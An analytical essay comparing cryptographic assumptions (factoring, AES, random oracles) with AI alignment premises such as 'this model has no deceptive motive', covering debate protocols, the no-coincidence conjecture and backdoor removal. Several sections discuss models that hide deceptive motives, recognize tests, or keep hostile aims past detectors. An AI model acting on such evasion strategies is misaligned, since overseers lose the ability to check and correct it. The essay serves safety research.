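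The biggest problem is defining what counts as success. Nobody has a procedure that takes a model's weights and determines whether it behaves well because doing so serves an unintended aim. An aim is defined as something that steers the system towards an outcome across many situations, but the definition does not specify how many situations or how strong the steering must be. Developers' intentions are vague too. If they wanted a helpful assistant and got one that flatters people, they could argue about whether flattery is an unintended aim or a clumsy version of the intended one. "Because" refers to what the model would do if good behavior stopped serving its aim, and to find out, a tester would have to create that situation and make it convincing to the model. Two competent people could study the same model and test results and still disagree about whether it has a deceptive motive, whereas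 they could settle a disagreement about a factorization by multiplying the factors.

Once the developer had a distribution and a test for success, she could choose a threshold. The size parameter, n, is harder to choose. She could let n be the number of adjustable numbers in the model, but a bigger model is probably better at hiding a motive, so her assumption would become less plausible as n grew, whereas a longer key makes a cryptographic assumption more plausible. She could let n be the effort spent examining the model if somebody showed that the chance of missing a motive shrinks steadily with effort, but nobody seems to have shown this. She could also do without growth rates, as Naor did, but then she would have no equivalent of switching to a longer key.

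The developer could replace the motive with something that anyone can check. She could assume, for example, that models trained by her method, when given tasks drawn at random from a published list, delete the record of their own actions in at most one task in 100,000. This assumption specifies every detail that matters, and an outsider could publicly refute it. But a model with a deceptive motive might never delete a record during a task on that list, and a model without one might delete records by mistake. The developer has made her premise precise by changing its subject from motives to deleted records. To conclude that a model has no deceptive motive, she needs another premise that connects the two, and that premise is as vague as her original one.

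### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some alignment researchers have stated assumptions as exactly as cryptographers do. Eric Neyman set one out in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The center's researchers want to explain mathematically why neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, behave as they do.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. But if 3 made up 11% of it, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

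Neyman's version is about circuits, which are networks of simple operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if each of its operations can be undone. For a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an efficient algorithm V, which receives C and an extra string π, such that:

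- for every C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

One can make a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n operations each, where every operation is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

Property P is very unlikely to arise by chance. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, the probability that there are none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason, such as flipping every bit, which turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason,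 which π can express briefly and V can check.

The conjecture allows V to make some mistakes. If the 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and so probably false. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. V has to accept the circuits that do, but the untouched bits are the only structure it can use, so it will also accept some that don't. What V does is therefore closer to assessing whether an explanation is plausible than to checking a proof.

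Because the statement is exact, people can study it mathematically. The researchers first tried a version about circuits with a single output bit that is always 1, but noticed that V could succeed without any explanation by running the circuit on a few inputs. That version was worthless despite being precise, so they replaced it. They admit that the current one might also be true for some uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, written by someone outside the center, proves that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under a further assumption.

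Although the conjecture is precise, it would be hard to test with a public challenge. The conjecture is that some V exists, so a refuter would have to defeat every possible V, and a single awkward circuit would not be enough. Neyman has suggested that a refutation might show that every V misses some circuit without exhibiting one. The Alignment Research Center also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

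If the conjecture is true, it supports the center's belief that neural networks have explanations too. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random one would, which also looks like an outrageous coincidence. The researchers hope to find explanations that a computer can use, even if people can't read them. A computer might then detect when a model produces an answer in a different way than it did in training, or estimate how often the model will do something disastrous.

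Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish that trained models are free of deception. Trained networks are not reversible circuits with property P, so extending the conjecture to them requires another conjecture. It also claims only that a short explanation exists. Finding one could be infeasible, just as finding the factors of N may be, although they are short and easy to check. The explanation of why a model does well in training might also be that it has a deceptive motive, and the conjecture could be true even if every trained model had one. The conjecture is a premise of a research program, and the center has said that the program might change direction if the conjecture proved false. It could not be the main premise of an argument that a particular model is safe.

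### Stability in debate

The other example is closer to how developers train models. In *debate*, two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. One of them, the prover A, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. They then break one of these claims into smaller ones, and repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

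In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest prover splits a false claim into smaller claims so that an opponent can't find the false one. Suppose A claims that N, the product of two large secret primes, is prime. A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. The opponent, B, can quickly test that N is not prime, so B knows that one of the ten claims is false. But B can't tell which one without factoring N, so the assumption that factoring is hard helps the dishonest side here.

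*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that B only has to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. A then chooses a claim to pursue and bets that B's estimate is too high or too low. In the example, B can give each interval a one in ten chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so A can't find a badly wrong estimate to bet against and gains almost nothing by lying.

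An honest prover pays for this. If N really were prime, B could give the same estimates for the ten intervals, and the argument would look just as doubtful. A needs an argument that survives small errors in B's estimates. The condition that the paper calls stability expresses this. Its current form, as the proofs use it, is:

- an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever B's joint probabilities make each smaller claim wrong with probability at most ε, they make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε.

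An argument whose ten steps must all be right has ρ = 10, so errors of 1% in each step can add up to 10% in the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on a majority of three separate pieces of evidence, ρ is only 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with how scientists who combine many studies leave out one at a time to see whether the result changes.

The first version of the paper had a different definition and a mistake in its main theorem. That definition limited how far B's probability for each claim could be from the truth *given the answers to the earlier claims*. But B can correlate the errors. For example, with three pieces of evidence, B can give each pair a 0.5% chance of being wrong together. Each piece is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if the errors were independent. The old definition doesn't cover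 B once the second piece's error depends on the first. Three researchers who later joined as authors were able to find and correct the mistake because the original authors had stated their assumptions exactly.

Suppose that honest answers have ρ-stable arguments, and that A can correctly answer every claim in them. Then, whatever B does, an honest A can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times A and B subdivide the argument. If A gives the right answer on only a fraction c of questions, a suitable B can limit A's reward to about c/ρᵈ⁺¹, so A does best by answering correctly. This limit does not depend on stability. If stability fails, an honest A may be unable to win, in which case the method rejects a correct answer, but A still does not gain by lying.

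Both results are about averages over many questions. The proof for B constructs its strategy by repeatedly correcting B's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It therefore shows that a good strategy of moderate size exists, but not that training would find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on questions about long texts, and the players ended up with strategies that were uninformative or exploited B's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to the training process rather than the small size of their models. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and B learned to match a stronger AI's verdicts rather than to win the game, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. It does show that the assumption that training reaches the right strategies needs to be tested separately.

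The theorem also treats the human judge as an oracle that answers simple questions correctly. Real judges make mistakes, some of them systematic. Naor asked whether cryptographers could one day make falsifiable assumptions about the abilities of the people who use their systems. Debate needs a falsifiable assumption about judges' abilities, and stability does not provide one.

Even if all this worked and A had a reason to answer correctly while its answers earned rewards, A could still have a deceptive motive. A model waiting for one great opportunity to deceive could answer every ordinary question correctly, and a single lie would hardly change its average over many questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes to add reliable human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible behavior, and training that continues while the model is in use. With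 these additions, it claims to deal well enough with unintended aims in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does great harm. A model that waits to deceive is most dangerous in high-stakes settings. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which supports work on debate, considers every existing protocol insufficient in at least some way.

### Assumptions from experiments

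Neyman's conjecture and the stability condition both started from theory. In 2025 the blog post *A perspective on AI safety* proposed starting instead from regularities that researchers have already observed in large models. Researchers would state each regularity as an explicit assumption, about either the average case or the worst case, and derive a defense that works if the assumption is true. Then they would try to break the defense. If they succeeded, they could check whether the method was at fault or the assumption was false. At present, a defense that stops every known attack may fail as soon as somebody designs a new one, and researchers may learn little from the failure.

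The post mentions regularities such as scaling laws, which predict how a model's average error falls as developers use more data and computing power. A researcher could assume that the next model trained by a certain method will have an error within 2% of the prediction. This assumption is easy to refute if it is false, and it has a natural size parameter. But average error is a poor guide to motives, since a model that intends to misbehave on one occasion can predict text just as well as one that doesn't.

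A more useful regularity seems to be the link researchers have found between patterns of activity inside models and particular ideas or behaviors. Suppose they found a pattern that usually appears when a model states something false that it has the information to correct. The average-case assumption would be that a detector for this pattern misses at most one lie in a hundred on a published set of questions. The worst-case assumption would be that no efficient attacker can find a question on which the model lies and the detector misses it. This second assumption is much stronger and looks very like a hardness assumption, but it depends on being able to identify lies. A tester can check that a statement is false, but to call it a lie she has to know what the model had represented as true, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal. The proposal would usefully make many premises about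 models more precise, but it does not provide the missing test for a deceptive motive.

### Cryptography's less exact assumptions

The discussion so far has used factoring to represent all of cryptography. This favors cryptographers, because many schemes in everyday use depend on assumptions that are stated less precisely.

Rabin's signatures need a public procedure that scrambles a message into a number, and many later schemes need something similar. Designers often prove such a scheme secure by treating the procedure as a *random oracle*, which answers each new input with a fresh random string and always gives the same answer to the same input. Real systems instead use a short fixed program whose output is not random, so the proof is exact but applies to a system that nobody can build. Naor observed that when designers try to state what they need from the real program, the result is often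 no simpler than "this system is secure".

Knowledge assumptions are stranger. Take the powers of 2 modulo 23, and suppose somebody has secretly chosen the exponent 3 and published 2³ = 8. You have to produce two numbers, a power of 2 and the same power of 8. You could choose the exponent 4, which gives 16 and 2. The *knowledge-of-exponent assumption* is that, with large numbers, choosing an exponent and raising both numbers to it is essentially the only way to produce such a pair, so anyone who produces one must know that exponent. Formally, for every efficient algorithm that outputs these pairs, there is another, about as fast, that outputs pairs with nearly the same probabilities and also outputs the exponent.

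Naor could not fit this assumption into any of his classes. To refute it, someone would have to produce an algorithm and show that no second algorithm reveals its exponents, and it is unclear how a judge could confirm that. The assumption that AES is secure is a little easier to test. It has a precise definition, which is that an attacker who may request encryptions and decryptions can't tell the cipher from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks of text. A judge can run a supposed attack and see whether it works, which makes the assumption somewhat falsifiable, but nobody has found a short public challenge for it.

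These examples show that people reasonably use ciphers whose assumptions fall short of the standard set by factoring, but not that cryptographers tolerate assumptions as vague as "this model has no deceptive motive". The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is perhaps the closest that cryptography comes to a claim about what is hidden inside a program, and even it defines every term. It avoids vagueness because anyone can check a proposed exponent by raising 2 to that power. Alignment researchers could try to define a model's aim in the same way, as whatever a second program reads out of the model's numbers, but they would still need a way to check that the second program had read it correctly.

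Cryptographers also treat their less exact assumptions as problems to solve. Naor thought the most outstanding problem raised by his classes was to design a cipher as fast as AES with a short public challenge. Designers had also been using random oracles to get a property that earlier researchers had already defined separately, which is that nobody can find an input with a specified rare relationship to its own output. Ilango and Lombardi proved that functions with strong forms of this property exist if certain stated problems are hard. Their proof replaces part of the pretense that a hash function is random with a claim that others can examine, though it does not justify every use of random oracles.

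In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, the cryptographers Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) complained of a sharp increase in new assumptions that were complicated to define and difficult to interpret, and warned that the lack of standards could damage the field's credibility. Some of the new assumptions were also hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Goldwasser and Kalai proposed a classification that built on Naor's. They wanted assumptions to be stated exactly, but their main principle was that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports.

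## Whether the assumption is about something other than the system it protects

Goldwasser and Kalai concluded that cryptographers should judge a new scheme by its assumption, because a reduction is only as good as the assumption behind it. In their view, the assumption should make a substantial claim about what computers can and cannot do. An assumption written to fit a single scheme may add nothing to the claim that the scheme is secure.

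Suppose a designer invents a scheme called Tumbler, which shuffles a message's letters into an order set by a secret key. She defines security by a game in which an attacker guesses which of two messages she encrypted. Her Tumbler assumption is that no efficient attacker wins this game against Tumbler noticeably more than half the time. She can then prove in one line that Tumbler is secure if the Tumbler assumption is true. Katz and Lindell point out in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that anyone can do this for any scheme, and that the assumption is precise as long as the definition of security is.

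The Tumbler assumption is false. An attacker who chooses AAAA and BBBB as the messages can tell at once which one she encrypted, because shuffling doesn't change the letters. She could add a step that replaces letters and make a new assumption about the new scheme. But critics would then have to start again, because little of what they learned about shuffling would help them judge whether the new assumption is true.

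Katz and Lindell give this as one reason not to accept such assumptions. They prefer an assumption that people have tested for years to one introduced just to prove a scheme secure. They also prefer assumptions that are stated simply, because these are easier to study and refute, and assumptions that many schemes can share. Researchers can sometimes support a shared assumption by showing that it follows from another that people already believe.

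Designers rarely assume outright that their scheme is secure. The inventor of a scheme called Tumbler might assume that "the output of a keyed shuffle looks random", which doesn't mention Tumbler. But if nobody would study keyed shuffles except to find out whether Tumbler is secure, this only rewords the assumption that Tumbler is secure. Naor made a similar complaint about attempts to specify what a real program must do to replace a random oracle.

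An assumption can also start out tied to one scheme and become more general. The RSA assumption is roughly that nobody can undo RSA's basic operation without the private key. When RSA was new, this said little more than that RSA worked. Later designers built other schemes on the same operation. One was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway designed. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, recounts that RSA's own company adopted it after Bleichenbacher's attack. OAEP resisted that attack although its designers had not thought of it, because their proof was meant to cover every attack of a general kind. (The proof used a random oracle, and other researchers later had to repair it.)

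Goldreich (2013), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, asked cryptographers always to state which assumption a result depends on, as complexity theorists do when a result depends on P≠NP. This is a weaker requirement than independence. He wanted them to write "we have a secure scheme, assuming A" instead of "we have a secure scheme". He allowed an exception when the assumption is obvious to every reader, which he thought was the case only for results based on one-way functions.

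Goldreich pictured the field as a network, with arrows from assumptions to the schemes that follow from them. Arrows can also start from schemes. The Tumbler theorem would be an arrow from Tumbler to itself. His rule permits that arrow, but it doesn't help anyone learn about Tumbler by studying something else. But someone who discovers a fast way to factor can follow the arrows from factoring to find every scheme whose proof relied on factoring being hard.

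### Three kinds of externality

*Externality* is the property of an assumption that it concerns something other than the system whose safety people infer from it. There are three ways to understand "something other", and they matter for different reasons:

- *Independence*: the assumption does not mention the system, openly or in disguise.
- *Outside interest*: people who don't use the system have their own reasons to find out whether the assumption is true.
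- *Inertness*: the object that the assumption describes behaves in a test as it would if nobody were testing it.

The factoring assumption is independent of the encryption schemes that rely on it. It concerns only algorithms and prime numbers, so one body of evidence can support many schemes. It also has outside interest, since mathematicians worked on factoring for centuries before anyone used it for encryption, and this brings in critics who have no stake in a scheme's success. Finally, it is inert, in that the factors of 77 are 7 and 11 whoever asks, so people can draw conclusions about use from the results of tests.

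An assumption can have some of these without the others. Tumbler has only inertness, because it shuffles a critic's message exactly as it shuffles a customer's. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the others but not inertness. Regulators, rival companies and people with asthma all had reasons to care about the cars' emissions, but in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars' software recognized official tests and cut pollution only during them.

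### When one assumption fails

When an assumption fails, every scheme that relies on it loses its support. Wikström showed that the damage can spread further, to assumptions with no known mathematical connection to the broken one. He had written software for mixing encrypted votes that depends on the discrete logarithm problem. Election authorities in Israel, Spain, Norway and Estonia have used it. In *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (2019), he imagined how somebody might destroy trust in such a system without breaking it.

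His attacker, Jenny, secretly discovers a fast way to factor. She then publishes a proof that she can either factor large numbers or solve a certain lattice problem, without revealing which. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs, and she can publish hers anonymously.

Suppose people had given each of the two assumptions a 1% chance of failing in the next few years. Now they know that at least one has failed, so each has about a 50% chance of having failed. In general, if δᵢ is the earlier probability that assumption i would fail, the new probability is at least δᵢ divided by the sum of the δs for all the assumptions Jenny names. For somebody who relies on the lattice problem to protect $10 million, the announcement raises the expected loss from $100,000 to about $5 million, though the lattice problem is as hard as ever. Jenny could not cause such an increase by breaking Tumbler,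 because everyone expected Tumbler to fail. A proof that she had broken either Tumbler or the lattice problem would leave the lattice problem with about a 1% chance of having failed.

This loss of trust may not matter for a secret message, which stays secret as long as the lattice problem is hard, whatever people believe. But it can matter for a signature. If Bob signs a promise to pay Alice and later denies it, Alice has to convince other people that nobody could have forged his signature. After Jenny's announcement she may not be able to convince them, even though nobody could have forged it.

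Wikström's remedies include combining two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. This works best if the schemes rely on assumptions that would not fail for the same reason. He thought factoring and discrete logarithms were too closely related for this, and that it would be better to pair either one with a lattice problem. He also favored general assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, because there are many candidates to choose from.

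Jenny's trick needs secrecy, and someone who found a deceptive motive in an AI model would probably name the model. But the reasoning about probabilities also applies to AI. If one developer's model turned out to have a deceptive motive, people should trust other models less, especially those trained with similar methods on similar data. Such models would be much more likely to share a cause of failure than factoring and lattices would. It is harder to say how much a *good* result for one model should raise confidence in another.

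### Carrying evidence from one case to another

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that evidence about some instances of a problem applies to the rest. For example, 2 has eleven distinct powers modulo 23. Someone whose device finds the exponents of these powers but always fails on 8 can still use it to find the exponent of 8. She picks a random exponent, say 4, and multiplies 8 by 2⁴ = 16 to get 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. She gives the device 13, it returns 7, and she subtracts 4 to get the right answer, 3. Because she picked 4 at random, the device was equally likely to receive any of the eleven powers, so its failure on 8 hardly matters.

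A problem is *randomly self-reducible* if anyone can convert each instance into random ones in this way and convert the answers back. If an algorithm finds one exponent in a hundred for some large prime, anyone can use it to find any exponent for that prime in about a hundred attempts, checking each answer by raising 2 to that power. So if one exponent is infeasible to find, nearly all of them are, and someone who generates a key at random doesn't have to worry that hard cases are rare.

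The conversion works only among exponents for the same prime. For factoring, nobody knows how to convert one product of two primes into another random one. Regev's theorem about learning with errors is stronger in this respect, because it relates the difficulty of random instances to that of problems on the hardest lattices. Cryptographers call such a proof a *worst-case to average-case reduction*.

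Nobody has a similar method for trained models. To test whether a model has a deceptive motive this way, a researcher would have to convert it into a random model of the same kind that had a deceptive motive if and only if the original did. She can get a random model by repeating the training from different initial weights, but the new model might have a deceptive motive that the original lacks, or lack one that the original has.

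She can still use ordinary sampling. If she trained a thousand models by the same method and a reliable examination found no deceptive motive in any of them, she could be 95% confident that the method produces such a motive less than about 0.3% of the time. This would be valuable evidence about another model trained the same way. But a developer's next release usually differs in size, data and training method, and she can't determine from sampling theory how far the result extends to it. For that, she would need another assumption about alignment.

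Random self-reducibility can help within a single model, though. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagined a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent filings. The seller has hidden a *backdoor* in the model, a secret way to control some of its answers. A cheat who pays the seller learns to change "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St.", and the model approves the filing. Earlier work had shown that a seller can make some backdoors undetectable to anyone who can't break standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to remove backdoors without detecting them, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs.

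They explain the idea with a faulty program that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common result will almost certainly be x + y, so the user never needs to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

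Something similar works for a model when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for an input x, the user picks two random points on a line with x, each of which, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. A model that is accurate on average will probably answer both correctly, even if the seller has corrupted every answer near x. The user draws a straight line through the two answers and extends it to x to get an estimate, then repeats the process and takes the median estimate. Small errors grow as the line extends. With n input variables, the basic method needs answers within δ/20n of the truth to give an answer within δ, and the seller can still control where in that margin the answer falls.

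The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the user can check on random examples. The only security assumption is that the correct answers are nearly linear, which is a claim about tax filings and not about the model. The seller, who controls the model, cannot control how filings relate to fraud. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor so broadly that it covers any hostile choice among the functions that are accurate on average. A model that gave rare bad answers because of its own deceptive motive would therefore count, and the user could correct those answers without knowing about the motive.

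This is the best example I know of replacing an assumption about a model with an assumption about something else, but it works only for tasks with a simple structure. Besides linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues cover polynomials and certain functions of bits, such as shallow decision trees. They prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct answers to a request like "write the program this customer needs". The method also corrects each answer separately, but an AI system that acts over days may do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

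### The objection from AES

AES is a difficulty for the claim that a trustworthy assumption must be about something other than the system it protects. A large share of the world's encrypted data depends on this cipher, and the assumption behind it is simply that AES is secure. Nobody has derived its security from factoring, lattices or any other problem that people studied for its own sake.

Part of the answer is that nobody uses AES alone. It encrypts one 128-bit block at a time, so designers have to build a method around it for longer messages. Bellare calls such ciphers *atomic primitives*, meaning building blocks that do not solve a user's problem until somebody combines them properly. The simplest method is to encrypt each block separately, but equal message blocks then give equal output blocks, so an eavesdropper can see repetitions however good the cipher is.

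For better methods there are reductions to the cipher. In one called CBC MAC, the sender passes a message through the cipher block by block, adding each result to the next block, and attaches the final result as a tag to show that nobody has altered the message. Bellare gives a bound on the chance that an attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks can forge a new one:

ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2ˡ

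Here l is the block length in bits and ε is the chance that an attacker with similar resources can tell the cipher from a random function. With AES's 128-bit blocks and about four billion messages of 1,024 blocks each, the second term is roughly one in six trillion. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about ε, so analysts can focus on the cipher without attacking CBC MAC separately. The assumption that AES is secure therefore doesn't depend on CBC MAC or the many other methods that use AES.

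That only moves the objection down a level, because the lowest-level assumption is still about something people invented to provide security. Bellare described the design of good atomic primitives as "more an art than a science". So cryptographers trust an assumption that isn't independent of the system it protects, and a critic can't reject an alignment premise just because it is about the model whose safety is in question.

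Other things make up for the lack of independence in AES. One is that AES is fixed and public. Its designers published every detail, and only the user's key is secret. People attacking AES today are attacking the same function as people did twenty years ago, so the failures of both count as evidence for the same claim.

AES also has a simple design. Daemen and Rijmen had entered the cipher in a competition under the name Rijndael. Their *Rijndael* (2001) describes it as a combination of moving bytes around and doing arithmetic in a small number system. They explained why they had chosen each part and how it resists the attacks known at the time. The cipher repeats nearly the same round of operations ten or more times, depending on key length, so analysts can attack versions with fewer rounds, as some did in 2026, to see how much margin the full cipher has.

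Finally, capable people tried to break AES before anyone had to rely on it. In 1998 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted fifteen candidates for a new standard cipher and asked cryptographers everywhere to analyze them. Dworkin (1999) reports that nearly 200 people met in Rome in March 1999 to discuss the candidates. NIST reduced the field to five and chose Rijndael as AES in October 2000. The competition gave the cipher scrutiny from outsiders that it would not otherwise have had, since each team had a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' ciphers.

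A developer could try to do the same for an AI model by publishing its weights, promising not to change them and inviting the world to look for signs of a deceptive motive. Some developers already publish their models' weights. But most of the leading models are secret, and developers replace them within months, well before critics could build up a record like the one for AES. A model also isn't simple in the way AES is. Daemen and Rijmen could give a reason for each operation in their cipher, but training sets billions of weights in a model, and nobody can say why a particular one has the value it does.

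### Models that recognize tests

Another advantage of AES is that it encrypts a block the same way for an analyst as for a bank, whereas an AI model may behave differently for a tester than for a customer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Their experiments also indicated that this awareness made the models less likely to act covertly.

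A model's weights are as fixed as AES during a test, but its behavior depends on its input, which may reveal that the model is being tested. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose a model with a deceptive motive recognizes 99 tests in 100 and misbehaves on the rest. If the tests are independent, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them, so a clean record would still be good evidence against a deceptive motive. But when the same few people write all the tests in the same style, a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. If it recognizes all of them, a clean record is no evidence against such a motive.

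Examining the numbers inside a model may avoid this problem, because the model can't rearrange them when somebody starts to look. But testing can still change a model more slowly, through its developers. If developers have a detector for hostile aims and retrain every flagged model until it passes, some of the retrained models will have lost the aim. Others may have kept it in a form that the detector misses, and the detector can't distinguish the two groups.

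Cipher designers also revise their work after an attack, and a revised cipher may resist only the attacks its designers already know about. They therefore settle on a final version and let outsiders attack it with new methods. AI developers could similarly keep some tests out of training and use them only on the finished model. They would have to avoid retraining the model whenever it failed, because after a few rounds the reserved tests would become part of the training.

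### Where three alignment premises fall

Of the three premises considered here, "this model has no deceptive motive" is the least external to the system it protects. It is about the system whose safety the developer wants to establish, much as the Tumbler assumption was about Tumbler. People outside the company have reasons to care whether it is true, but if the model is secret, they can do little to find out. The model may also recognize their tests. The developer could supply at most two of the things that make up for AES's lack of independence: a fixed public object and, if she kept the model in use for years, a long period of attack.

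Another assumption might be that a certain training method produces a model with a deceptive motive at most one time in a thousand. This isn't about any particular model, and it matters to every developer who uses a similar method. University researchers can test the method on smaller models, though they need a further assumption to apply their results to larger ones. The method is only a procedure for adjusting numbers, so it can't recognize a test. But researchers learn about it by examining the models it produces, and those models may be able to recognize one. The assumption is therefore more external than one about a single model, but some of the same doubts apply to the evidence for it.

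Among the alignment assumptions, the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture is the most clearly about something other than the system it protects. It is about reversible circuits in general and doesn't mention trained models. A mathematician with no interest in AI might enjoy trying to refute it, and a circuit computes the same output whoever supplies the input. The conjecture resembles the factoring assumption in all three respects.

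However, the no-coincidence conjecture is also the furthest from the conclusion that a developer wants. Rabin's assumption was about factoring and his conclusion was about a signature scheme, but he had a reduction to connect them. Without a reduction, the less an assumption has to do with the system it is supposed to protect, the more premises the developer needs, and some of these will be about the model itself. To get from the no-coincidence conjecture to her conclusion, for example, she would have to assume that an explanation of her model would reveal a deceptive motive if it had one.

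## What years of failed attacks show

People believe factoring is hard mainly because many have looked for a fast method and failed. They trust AES for the same reason. A *testing history* is the record of competent, motivated and published attempts to refute an assumption. Cryptographers often sum it up as a number of years, which leaves out most of what matters.

A failed attack is strong evidence for an assumption only if the attack would probably have succeeded had the assumption been false. A student who spends an afternoon looking for a fast way to factor learns almost nothing when she finds none, because she would very likely have failed even if one existed. A team of specialists that fails after a year learns more. A second team that spends another year on the same idea adds little evidence, since whatever stopped the first team would probably stop the second. A failed attempt using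 an idea from another branch of mathematics adds much more.

Rewards attract attackers, but some rewards also keep successful attacks out of the record. A spy who breaks a cipher gains most by telling nobody. In 1974 designers at IBM found an attack that compares the encryptions of messages that differ in a chosen way, and they kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics published it only around 1990, so in the meantime a cipher could look unbroken to the public while a few people knew how to break it.

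Failed attacks often go unpublished too, because journal editors want attacks that work. An outsider therefore can't easily tell a cipher that fifty experts failed to break from one that nobody examined. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, asked AI companies to help by reporting what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had put into each.

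An assumption's age doesn't directly measure how well it has been tested. For example, a cipher from 1990 that only three people have read is older than AES but much less tested.

### Factoring

The obvious way to factor N is to divide it by every prime up to its square root. For an 829-bit number, that could take more than 2⁴⁰⁰ divisions. Faster methods use the fact behind Rabin's proof, that two numbers with the same square modulo N often yield a factor.

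If N = 1,649, the squares of 41 and 43 leave remainders of 32 and 200 when divided by N. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with N, and N = 17 × 97.

The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. With enough remainders made of small primes, a computer can always find some whose product is a square. Most of the work lies in finding them, and they are rarer among large numbers than among small ones. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, takes about e^√(ln N × ln ln N) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number field sieve, which John Pollard suggested in 1988 and others developed over the next few years, works in a larger number system where the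 numbers to be split into small primes are smaller. It takes about

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. Both formulas leave out terms that matter less as N grows. Nobody has since published a much better method for ordinary computers that works on every N.

People had known about factoring for more than two thousand years, but most of this progress came within about fifteen years of RSA's appearance in 1977. RSA gave people a reason to work on the problem, and they now had computers to work on it with. The earlier centuries are therefore much weaker evidence that factoring is hard than their length suggests.

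The inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge in 1977. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and computers of the day. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, after eight months, using the quadratic sieve. Teams using the number field sieve then factored challenge numbers of 512 bits in 1999, 768 bits in 2009 and 829 bits in 2020. The 829-bit number took about as much work as one processor core could do in 2,700 years.

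In September 2026 the 896-bit challenge number was factored as well, with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but without a faster method. By the formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number should take about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, should take more than 200 billion times as much work as the 829-bit number.

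This history is better evidence than an unbroken string of failures would be. Attackers have kept making measurable progress, and for thirty years that progress has come from bigger computers and careful engineering of a known method. If somebody found a new method and used it in public, a new record would come well before the date the formula gives. The 896-bit result is still only weak evidence about whether AI can find such a method, because completing a known computation is a different task from inventing a new one.

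### How new proposals have done

Factoring has survived years of attacks, and anyone who looked only at assumptions that survived would expect too much of a new one. The proposals that cryptographers sent to NIST, the institute that ran the AES competition, are a fairer sample. In 2017 NIST accepted 69 public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Professionals had designed most of them and stated exactly what they claimed.

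In 2023, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who worked on several of the submissions and often criticizes NIST, counted 33 of the 69 (48%) as broken. His count included schemes that fell short of the security level NIST required but were not completely broken. Of the 33, 21 failed during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. The other 12 failed later, and they made up 25% of the 48 that were unbroken after that round.

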